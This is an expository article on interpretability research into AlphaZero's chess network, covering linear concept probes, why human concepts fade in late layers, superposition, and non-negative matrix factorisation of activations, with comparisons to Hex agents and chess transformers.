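# Unsupervised concept discovery in the late layers of deep reinforcement learning networks

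## The network, its layers and the concept probe

Unsupervised concept discovery is the attempt to find out what a trained neural network represents without first listing what to look for. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its activation. In deep reinforcement learning, a network with many layers learns from a reward, such as the result of a game, instead of from examples that people have labelled. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent, so researchers have to work that out after training.

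Chess is a good domain for comparing a network's activations with human concepts because players have a rich vocabulary for the game, with terms such as material, mobility, king safety and pins. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing any human games. A team mostly from DeepMind and Google, with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared AlphaZero's activations with human concepts in a 2021 preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The journal version, published under the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), reported that many human concepts appear in the network. But some of them fade in the late layers, the ones nearest the output, and the team could not explain most of the patterns that an unsupervised method extracted there.

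### How AlphaZero learns

The network follows *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its input is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of a chessboard. Most of them record where each kind of piece stood over the last eight positions; the rest record castling rights, the side to move and a few counters. The network outputs a list of probabilities p over 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero. It also outputs a number v, an estimate of the game's expected result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

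AlphaZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the network to examine lines of play, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability under p. Each simulation follows one line of play, called a rollout, from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability under p, that have led to good values so far, and that the search has seldom tried. In training, the search runs 800 simulations per move, and the share of visits that each move receives becomes a second set of probabilities, π. π is usually a better guide than p because it reflects some looking ahead.

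That gap drives the learning. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing moves by search, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (o − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where o is the actual result of the game and the sum runs over moves a. The first term pulls v towards the result. The second pulls p towards the search's verdict, and the third keeps the weights small. Better weights make for a better search, which makes for better targets. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 steps on 44 million games of chess, which took nine hours on a great deal of hardware; McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps.

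The loss has no term for king safety or the value of a bishop, and it does not reward the network for representing a position as a person would. If such concepts appear in the activations, it is because they help the network predict game results and search probabilities.

McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. Their findings therefore concern the probabilities p before any search, and the move with the highest probability may not be the one AlphaZero would play after searching.

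### Twenty residual blocks

The network has 20 residual blocks between its input and its outputs. For convenience, each block counts as one layer. Each block outputs an 8 × 8 × 256 array, with 256 numbers, or channels, for each of the 64 squares, for a total of 16,384 numbers.

A residual block computes a correction and adds it to what it received. In the form that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives,

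z_new = ReLU(z + g(z))

where z is the incoming activation, g stands for two convolutions (operations that combine the numbers on each square with those on nearby squares, using the same weights all over the board), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The journal version writes the simpler z + f(z), without the outer ReLU. The difference looks pedantic, but the ReLU guarantees that no entry of an activation is ever negative, and non-negative matrix factorisation, one of the unsupervised methods, depends on that.

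Suppose one channel on one square holds the number 3. If the correction there is 0, the next block receives 3. If the correction is 1.5, the next block receives 4.5. If the correction is −3 or lower, the next block receives 0, and no later block can recover the original number unless another channel holds some information about it. So a block can carry information forward, alter it or drop it. Carrying it forward is easiest, since the block only has to add 0, but blocks don't have to do this, so there is no reason to expect the twentieth activation to preserve everything in the first nineteen.

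After block 20 the network splits into two short final parts. The policy head turns the last activation into the move probabilities, and the value head turns it into v. Both heads take only the output of block 20 as input, so information in the late layers affects play only through these heads.

### The probe

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. A simple example is the bishop pair function, which returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take many values, such as the difference in the number of pawns. The team wrote 116 concepts and borrowed more from Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program whose evaluation function adds up handcrafted scores for features such as mobility, threats and king safety. This broad definition lets a computer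 label a hundred thousand positions without help, but it limits concepts to those somebody has already managed to program.

A concept probe is a simple model that predicts the concept's value from a layer's activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. Training a probe changes the probe's own weights and leaves the network's weights alone. For a concept with continuous values, the prediction is

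prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

with one weight for each of the 16,384 numbers and a constant b. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function squeezes the same sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average of (prediction − true value)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second part is the L1 penalty, which adds a term for each weight in proportion to its size. Weights that improve the fit too little to offset their penalty go to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse, meaning it uses only some of the numbers in the layer. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 free weights and 100,000 training positions could fit a good deal of noise. McGrath and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, λ, by cross-validation, checking which value predicted best on data left out of the fitting.

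The probe is scored on 30,000 further positions not used in training. For continuous concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing (50% accuracy) scores zero.

A toy example with a layer of three numbers shows the arithmetic. The concept is the pawn difference, which is the player's pawns minus the opponent's. Because activations cannot be negative, the network uses the first number for a surplus, the second for a deficit, and the third for something else. Suppose training has given the probe the weights 1, −1 and 0, with b = 0. Here are four test positions.

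| Position | Activation | True difference | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 3) | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The probe's squared errors sum to 1. Always predicting the average, which is 0, would give a sum of 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so r² = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The L1 penalty on these weights is 2λ. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the third number would add another 0.2λ, so training would produce that weight only if it reduced the error by more than 0.2λ.

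### Controls, and what the score measures

A probe might score 0.9 only because the concept is easy to predict from the board. The first control is therefore to train the same probe on the raw input. If it scores 0.9 there too, the network's blocks have not made the concept easier to predict.

The second control replaces the concept with random targets. McGrath and colleagues report a score of zero everywhere, which is evidence that the probe doesn't produce high scores by itself, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. If each position gets its own independent random label, nothing could predict the labels of unseen positions, so any probe would score about zero on a properly held-out test set.

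They also probe the network before training, when its weights are still random. When Alain and Bengio did this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make information easier to decode without having learned anything, so a convincing result has to beat them as well.

A probe can do better at block 10 than on the raw board, which seems puzzling. A concept, as defined above, is a function of the input, so the input completely determines its value. Each layer is computed from the one before, so no later layer can contain information that the input lacks, a result known as the data processing inequality.

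The answer is that the probe measures how accessible the information is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the point with encrypted messages. In Shannon's classical theory, an intercepted message can carry full information about the enemy's plans even if nobody is able to read it, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code. For everyone else, decryption makes information available that was useless before. Xu and colleagues measure what a limited observer can use as

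I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of predictors that the observer may use, and H_V is the lowest average surprise about Y that any of them achieves, first without seeing X and then with it. The formula gives Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and r² times the variance of Y when V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread. A rising r² therefore means that the blocks have done computation that a linear observer could not have done itself. This interpretation is exact at least for the best linear predictor, which the penalised probe approximates.

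A low probe score shows only that a linear model cannot recover the concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly non-linear encoding can contain plenty of information even if a restricted predictor can use little of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case from language models in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. If a concept's score falls in deeper layers, the network may have discarded the concept or re-encoded it, and a linear probe cannot distinguish between the two.

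Concepts such as mobility may not stay readable in AlphaZero's late layers, even though class labels do in image classifiers. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a residual network for photographs, the error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But they were probing for the same categories that the network was trained to output. AlphaZero is trained to output only move probabilities and a value, not mobility.

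McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method establishes correlation, not causation. A high score means that a linear probe can read the concept from the layer, but the rest of the network may not do so.

### Features, superposition and interventions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along that direction raises the probe's prediction, while moving it at right angles leaves the prediction unchanged. Many researchers suspect that networks also represent information as directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features of the input this way. A feature, in this sense, is a direction or pattern in activations that someone proposes as a unit of what the network represents. It need not line up with any single channel.

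A layer often cannot give each feature its own channel if there are more features than channels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists among the assumptions of the toy models that potential concepts vastly outnumber the available neurons, which seems a safe assumption for chess. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as accepting a little interference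 between features in exchange for capacity, with rare or unimportant features the easiest to pack in.

A single channel may respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to inspect. How much this happens in a given network has to be measured. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates it in very small networks and states that it is unclear what carries over to real ones.

Researchers test whether a feature affects the network's output by altering the feature and running the rest of the network as usual. There are three standard ways to alter it.

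Ablation removes part of an activation, for example by setting a channel to zero or subtracting the component along a feature's direction. If the move probabilities and the value stay the same, the network was probably not relying on that feature in that position, although a second copy of the feature elsewhere in the network could have compensated.

Patching replaces all or part of an activation with values recorded from another input. For example, two positions might differ only in whether a knight is pinned. If copying one block's activation from the first position into the second switches the network's preferred move to the one it preferred in the first, the copied values carried the information that caused the difference in moves.

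Steering moves an activation along a feature's direction by a chosen amount without changing anything else. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used probe directions for steering as well as for measurement. Adding a direction for king safety should raise the value estimate, and subtracting it should lower the estimate. If neither happens, the probe has found information that can be read from the activations but that the value head doesn't use.

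### What "unsupervised" means

A concept probe requires a concept that a person has already named and programmed. Unsupervised methods take activations, and sometimes the search tree, without concept labels and return candidate features. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in AlphaZero's internal space can represent, which allows for concepts that people have no word for.

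People still choose the positions, the layer and usually the number of features to extract. The method outputs unlabelled numbers, so a chess player must then look at the positions where a feature is strong and work out what, if anything, they have in common.

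## What concept probes miss in the late layers

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a probe score for each concept at every block and at many points during training. The positions come from human games and stay the same throughout, so any change in score from one block to the next comes from the activations. A second training run produced similar results.

Several of AlphaZero's concept probe scores fall in the late layers. If the network computed human concepts and then kept them in a readable form, every score would rise with depth and level off.

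| Concept | What it measures | Score by depth in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout |
| Piece-count difference | One side's pieces minus the other's | Rises with depth |
| Threats | Stockfish's weighted score for attacks | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
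| Material | Stockfish's piece values, adjusted for position | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's bonus for combinations such as the bishop pair | Peaks early, then drops sharply |

Part of the rise over the first blocks occurs because convolutions only combine nearby squares, so the network needs several blocks to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the other. Short-range captures therefore become readable before long-range ones. The score for mate threats, however, keeps rising to the end, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search.

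The late-layer drop in probe scores for material appears only after about 100,000 training steps, so AlphaZero learned whatever causes it. But scores for imbalance decline in the late layers at every point in training, so learning can't fully explain that decline. Some of it may come simply from passing the position through many layers.

Some concepts do not score well at any depth. Many of these concern pawns, for example the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop.

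### What the largest errors have in common

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance in Stockfish's score unexplained. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the probe's errors were just noise. For the total-score probe at block 10 of the fully trained network, they examined the test positions with errors beyond the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

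Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. White is a queen down for now, but the recapture will level the material. Stockfish's evaluation function can return a misleading score here without harm, because Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges and doesn't rely on an evaluation made halfway through one. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the recapture. The probe was fitted to Stockfish's score, but its only input was AlphaZero's activations, which apparently reflect the position's value after the recapture.

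These errors therefore look like a disagreement between two ways of evaluating a position. The outliers also lie close together in a two-dimensional map of the activations, which suggests that AlphaZero represents them similarly. The team reports that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried and that they did not tune the cutoff, so they did not search for a good example.

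Still, the evidence is weak. McGrath and colleagues don't say how often White can take Black's queen in ordinary test positions, or in other positions that Stockfish scores badly for White. A dozen extreme errors also can't account for the quarter of the variance that the probe leaves unexplained, and the team expects that most probe errors are simply failures of the probe. Block 10 is also in the middle of the network. The analysis shows how a difference in evaluation can lower a probe's score, but not that this happens in the late layers.

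### Fading concepts and missing labels

Some labelled concepts become harder to read in AlphaZero's late layers. Separately, these layers contain structure that nobody has a label for, including most of the patterns the unsupervised method extracted.

A probe's r² measures how much of the concept's variance the activation explains, not how much of the activation the concept explains. For example, a probe that predicts the piece-count difference perfectly from three of the 16,384 numbers in a layer scores 1 but leaves the other 16,381 unexplained. Conversely, every concept on the list could score zero in a layer that would be easy to describe using concepts nobody has thought of.

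A drop in the probe score for threats is no evidence that AlphaZero has replaced threats with a superhuman concept. A better probe might recover a concept whose score has dropped, but probing can't find concepts that researchers didn't think to test for.

### Why a labelled concept might fade

A probe may fail on a late block because the block has discarded the information. Suppose an early block represents material as +3 and threats as −2, and a late block keeps only the sum, +1. The value head can use the sum, but no probe could recover the two components from it, because 0 and +1 also add up to +1. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest that the fading concepts are probably intermediate results that later blocks use but that don't feed directly into the heads.

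This explanation fits imbalance well, because imbalance contributed almost nothing when the team fitted the network's value estimate v to six of Stockfish's scores. The explanation fits material less well, because material predicts v strongly. Something closely related to material has to reach the value head, even if Stockfish's version of it has become hard for a probe to detect.

There are other reasons to doubt that the late layers lose these concepts completely. McGrath and colleagues point out that the policy head needs the positions of the pieces to put probability on legal moves. They traced one channel on the square e4 that responded to opposing central pawns from block 1 to block 20. Stockfish computes threats, material and imbalance from the position alone, so all three can in principle be recovered from any layer that preserves the position. The late blocks may have dropped only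 the computed values.

One could test whether information about material is really lost by block 20 by looking for pairs of positions with nearly identical activations there but very different material scores. Many such pairs would be good evidence of loss. Failure to recover the score with increasingly powerful probes would be weaker evidence, since an even more powerful probe might succeed.

A second possibility is that the concept is still there in a non-linear form. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) demonstrated this in a small case in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, on chess positions encoded as 768 numbers. It learned to rebuild them almost perfectly from the 32 numbers in its narrowest layer, so those 32 numbers must have recorded, for instance,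 whether White still had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on that layer became worse at detecting the queen. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend much better.

This clearly shows that a linear probe's score can fall while the information remains. It is unclear how far the result applies to AlphaZero, because the fall happened over training rather than depth, and AlphaZero's layers are not compressed into 32 numbers.

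One test is to train the same kind of non-linear probe on AlphaZero's late layers and on the raw board, then check whether the late activations allow a given accuracy with fewer examples or a simpler probe. The comparison is needed because a powerful probe could recover the piece positions from the late layers and compute Stockfish's threat score itself, so its accuracy alone would be little evidence that AlphaZero represents the score.

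The concept may also be spread over too many numbers for a sparse probe. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is positive on the square of any queen the player can capture and zero elsewhere. A linear probe needs a separate weight for each of the 64 squares. Captures on a1, for example, are rare, so the L1 penalty may push the weight there to zero, and the probe would then miss every capture on a1 even though the channel records them all.

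Two changes would test whether the probe's sparsity penalty causes the low scores in the late layers. One is to weaken the penalty and train on more positions, and the other is to use a probe with one weight per channel for the whole board. If the late scores recover under either change, sparsity was lowering them. Sparsity alone can explain a low score, but it can explain a drop from the early blocks to the late ones only if the late blocks spread the concept more widely.

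Finally, the network may weigh threats differently from Stockfish. The threats concept combines a fact (which pieces are under attack) with a judgement (how much each attack matters), so a low probe score could mean that the network doesn't represent the fact or that it judges the attacks differently. Probing the facts separately can help tell these apart, and McGrath and colleagues did this for some of them. Their probes predict quite accurately whether a player can capture the queen and whether there is a mate threat, so AlphaZero does compute particular threats even though the combined score is hard to decode.

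The results for material point the same way, and I think they are the most informative in the whole set of profiles.

The simple piece-count difference becomes easier to decode deeper in the network, while Stockfish's material score, which also adjusts for where the pieces stand, becomes harder to decode. The late blocks are more likely to be losing Stockfish's particular adjustments than information about material, since losing that information should make both measures harder to decode.

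A similar problem appears in Stockfish 14.1, which can evaluate a position with either a handwritten function or a small neural network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two and found that the handwritten king safety score agreed poorly with the network's activations. In positions where the two evaluations clashed, the handwritten function often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen, and the network was more realistic. The poor agreement therefore reflects the handwritten definition of king safety more than it reflects the network.

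A difference in valuation is the best-supported explanation for material, but only one of several possible explanations for threats. The evidence on imbalance is largely inconclusive.

### When a high score misleads

High scores can also be misleading, because a probe may detect a confounder, something that tends to occur with the concept, instead of the concept itself. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the confounder occurs with the concept there too.

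Pálsson and Björnsson tested how closely probe scores reflect a concept's importance to play. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time removing every training position that contained a certain concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against a normally trained one. They measured the concept's importance by the loss in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Removing positions in which only one side had a bishop pair lowered Elo by 21.7 points, while doing the same for knight pairs lowered it by 10.0, even though probes detected the two concepts almost equally well.

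For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on a network trained without any examples of the concept as on the normal one, so they were detecting something the network had not learned from such examples. Across the six concepts, importance had a correlation of 0.69 with the linear probe's accuracy and 0.92 with the drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy when the concept was left out of training. Six concepts are very few for a correlation, but the results for the bishop and knight pairs support the same conclusion.

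Changing a concept and observing the network's response would be more convincing, but chess concepts are entangled. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so one can't change "the queen can be captured" without changing other concepts. Editing the activation leaves the board unchanged but may produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes.

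### Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an eight-layer AlphaZero-style agent that played Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of pieces. This agent is the closest comparison to the chess network because it also learned by reinforcement from self-play and search.

The concepts Lovering and colleagues tested are patterns of cells that Hex players learn to recognise. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the pieces through the other. The researchers generated two versions of boards with and without each pattern. In the short-term version, chains already join the pattern to the edges, so completing it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone and helps only later. As a control,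 they trained the same probes on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex.

Probes detected the short-term concepts best in the final layers and the long-term ones best in the middle layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers gave the same result. This is more telling than the chess profiles because the board pattern is the same in the short-term and long-term versions of a concept. The layer where probes detect a bridge best therefore depends on what the bridge means for the game at that moment.

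Lovering and colleagues conjecture that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board and so take more layers to compute, or may bear directly on the choice of move and so be represented close to the output. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the short-term boards also contain the chains to the edges. It also identifies only the best layer, so it doesn't show how steeply probe accuracy for the long-term concepts declines in later layers.

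They see a similar division in the AlphaZero chess results, where checks, queen captures and mate threats are more readable in late layers, while material and imbalance are more readable in early ones. They describe this sorting as informal, and they did it after seeing the results.

The Hex agent also did poorly with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected this concept less well, and in a quarter of the tests the trained agent still wasted moves on such cells. Its training rewarded winning regardless of speed, so a wasted move in a game already won carried no penalty, and the network may have had little use for a concept that people find useful.

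### Stockfish and two transformers

Probing results for Stockfish's network provide little evidence about late layers. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* compares the input with the first hidden layer and finds that every concept is more readable in the hidden layer. After the early layers, the network splits into eight paths, depending on how many pieces remain, and the study did not probe these. The increase over one layer doesn't show whether concepts become more or less readable later.

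Probe accuracy does drop in a much deeper chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Ruoss and colleagues built the network and trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six themes, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. A logistic probe was right 70–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but only 50–65% of the time by layer 15, compared with about 50% for guessing.

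The probe results don't establish the paper's conclusion that late layers drift towards "alien" representations. Two of the three probes read only the last of the model's 79 input tokens, the one from which it predicts a move's value. The themes could still be represented at the other tokens. The third probe reads all the tokens and also shows a decline, but it was the least accurate of the three throughout, so its results are weak evidence against this possibility.

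Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each theme. The paper reports that probes trained on standard chess were 10–20% less accurate on these positions, but the falls in its results table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and most are below 10. The team infers that the model relies on memorised patterns. It may, but probes often lose accuracy on positions unlike those used to fit them, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 also scored low, though 40 examples per theme is a small training set.

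Probe accuracy hardly drops in a different transformer. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model to predict the next move in human games. The model received only lists of moves, so it had to infer where the pieces stood. Linear probes for the piece on each square reached an accuracy of 0.95 in layers 6 to 8 and still had 0.94 in layer 12. The model needs the positions of the pieces to predict a legal move, which may be why they stay readable to the end. They also found that editing the represented board worked best in layers earlier than those where the probes were most accurate, so the layer with the highest probe accuracy is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

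### How general is the drop?

Human concepts do not always fade with depth. Mate threats in AlphaZero, the short-term concepts in Hex and the board positions in Davis and colleagues' model all remain readable near the output. Pálsson and Björnsson describe similar variety in Go, where a linear probe read simple patterns better in early layers and more abstract ideas, taken from human commentators' words, better in late ones.

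A more modest generalisation is that late layers keep information readable when the output directly requires it. This fits most of the results, but one can always explain a faded concept after the fact by saying the output didn't need it. A fair test would require predicting which concepts will fade before running the probes. Among reinforcement learners, the evidence here comes from AlphaZero's chess network and a family of small Hex agents, and only the chess results show the readability of labelled concepts dropping sharply after an early peak.

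## Splitting activations into non-negative factors

McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to look for structure without concept labels. NMF rebuilds all of a layer's activations by adding up a small number of recurring patterns, called factors. A person then looks at where each factor is strong and tries to name it. The journal version of the study describes this as a first step towards unsupervised concept discovery. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later pursued the same aim with a different method.

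### How the factorisation works

The first step is to flatten the board, so that a block's output becomes a table with 64 rows, one per square, and 256 columns, one per channel. McGrath and colleagues did this for 10,000 positions and stacked the tables into a matrix Z with 640,000 rows. NMF then approximates Z as the product of two smaller matrices,

Z ≈ ΩF

where no entry of Ω or F may be negative. F has K rows, and each row is a factor, a fixed recipe of channels. Ω has K columns, and its entries are weights that give the amount of each factor on each square of each position. The fitting procedure looks for the Ω and F that minimise

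sum over all entries of (Z − ΩF)²

The team chose K = 36, so Ω and F together summarise the layer in about 23 million numbers, about a seventh of the 164 million in Z.

To interpret a factor, one shades the 64 squares of a position according to the factor's weights in Ω. If the shaded squares are always the ones a bishop attacks, the factor is probably related to bishop attacks.

The fit uses no chess concepts, but it treats every square as a separate example, which affects what it can find. Each factor is the same combination of channels on a1 as on h8, so a single factor can cover the whole board. This is hard for a sparse probe with separate weights for each square. However, NMF does not combine information across squares, so it can find "a bishop attacks this square" only if the network already encodes that fact in the square's own activations.

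### Why nothing may be negative

Sums and products of non-negative numbers can't be negative, so the closest NMF can get to reconstructing an activation of −2 is 0. AlphaZero's activations are never negative because each block ends with a ReLU.

Requiring non-negative values also makes the factors easier to interpret. If weights could be negative, a method could rebuild a simple activation by adding one large pattern and subtracting most of it with another, and neither pattern would mean much alone. NMF can only add factors together, so if a factor is present on a square, the others can't cancel its contribution there.

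But a network can also encode something by lowering a channel's value. Suppose a channel is 5 when the king is safe and 3 when it is exposed. No factor can subtract 2, so NMF has to represent the exposed king as a low value of some factor that is high when the king is safe. Someone who studies the squares where that factor is strongest will see ordinary positions.

The number of factors, K, also limits what NMF can find. With K = 36, NMF returns only 36 factors for a layer of 256 channels. If the layer is in superposition, it has more features than channels, so NMF must merge most of the features or leave them out. Raising K doesn't solve this by itself. At K = 256, NMF can reconstruct the activations perfectly by making each factor a single channel, which is useless. Above 256, there are many more perfect solutions, and squared error can't be used to choose between them. Sparse autoencoders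 learn a large set of features but use only a few for each input, and this added constraint can be used to choose.

### The 720 factors

McGrath and colleagues ran NMF separately on each of the 20 blocks, with 36 factors per block and 720 in total. Some are easy to interpret. One group shows the network computing diagonal moves over several blocks, which fits the short reach of each convolution. Another factor appears to count how many opposing pieces can reach each square. A third seems to mark good moves. That label is much vaguer, and it is a useful test case for what an explanation should achieve.

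Some of these readings deserve more confidence than others. A short program can count the opposing pieces that can reach a square, so anyone with the factor's weights can compare that count with the factor's weight on the square over thousands of positions. In this case, NMF provides a candidate concept that a person can label and test in the usual way. "Good move" has no such definition. The factor could be compared with the network's own move probabilities, but a match would show only that the factor resembles the output, not why the network prefers those moves.

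Both versions of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* report that most of the late-layer factors remain unexplained. The team judged this rather than measuring the share, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and another group of chess players might count different factors as explained.

In the journal version, the team connects this with the probe results. Many probe scores level off or fall with depth, so the team infers that its concepts mainly describe the earlier layers. It suggests that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside its list of concepts. The factor that seems to mark good moves would fit the first suggestion, but one loosely named factor is weak evidence for it.

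The team published the factors online for a range of positions but considered it technically infeasible to share the network's weights. Outsiders can therefore propose names for the factors, but they can't remove a factor from the network to see how its play changes.

### Two answers to the same problem

A more basic difficulty is that NMF may have several equally good solutions. For example, in a layer with three channels, two different pairs of factors can exactly rebuild the activations at the same three squares.

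| Square | Activation | Weights on (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | Weights on (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| B | (1, 1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| C | (3, 2, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

For square A, for example, 2/3 × (3, 1, 0) + 1/3 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1). Both pairs have an error of zero and every entry is non-negative, but they would lead to different explanations. With the first pair, A and B are pure examples of one factor each, while with the second, no square is a pure example of either factor. Someone naming the first factor would see it missing from B in one drawing and present there in the other.

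The factors (2.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 2.5) also work, as do infinitely many pairs in between.

Zeros in the data can remove this freedom. If two of the squares had the activations (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the second pair would be the only exact solution with two factors, apart from harmless rescaling (doubling a factor and halving its weights), because any alternative would need a negative entry. Since the ReLU sets many numbers to exactly zero, AlphaZero's activations may determine the factors better than this toy layer does. Repeating the fit from different random starting points would show whether the same factors come back. There is little point in trying to interpret a late factor that changes from one fit to the next.

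### Why the late factors might resist explanation

McGrath and colleagues suggest three reasons why they couldn't explain more of the late factors. The number of factors, K, may be wrong, the activations may no longer line up with the squares of the board, or the factors may be too complex to understand without the layers before them.

A K that is too small can make NMF merge unrelated concepts. Suppose a layer has one channel each for pins, forks and passed pawns, and each concept occurs alone and equally often, with activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With K = 2, NMF could keep pins and forks and ignore passed pawns, for a total squared error of 1. Or it could keep pins and merge the other two into the factor (0, 1, 1). It would then reconstruct forks and passed pawns both as (0, ½, ½), with an error of ½ each, so the total is again 1. No two-factor solution has a lower error,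 so dropping a concept and blending it with another fit equally well. In the blended case, a chess player would see a factor that is strong for both forks and passed pawns and would struggle to say what they have in common, even though the network represents them in separate channels.

*Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) gives a little evidence on how many features a game-playing network might need. DuPlessie trained sparse autoencoders on small networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. For the best players, 400 to 550 of the autoencoder's features ever became active, compared with 512 neurons in the network. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) suggests that this may in some sense be the true number of features for the task. If AlphaZero also needed about as many features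 as it has channels, 36 would be far too few. But an Atari network is a weak guide to a chess network, and DuPlessie also notes that the autoencoders may have failed to generalise.

A wrong K can explain why late factors are harder to read than early ones only if the late layers need more factors. Comparing the reconstruction error at K = 36 across the blocks would help test this. If the error is much larger in the late blocks, K is a plausible cause, and the next step would be to refit those blocks with 100 or 200 factors.

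The suggestion about alignment matters for the drawings because shading e4 with a factor's weight assumes that the activations stored at e4 describe e4. This is a safe assumption in the early blocks, but after 20 blocks the network could have moved information anywhere. For example, the activations at an empty corner square might hold information about the opposing king.

In the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, both convolutions in the policy head are 1 × 1, so they combine the channels on each square without using neighbouring squares. The 4,672 conceivable moves consist of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. The raw score for moving a knight from g3 to f5 therefore depends only on the 256 numbers that block 20 outputs at g3. Any information about f5 that the policy head uses must already be in those numbers.

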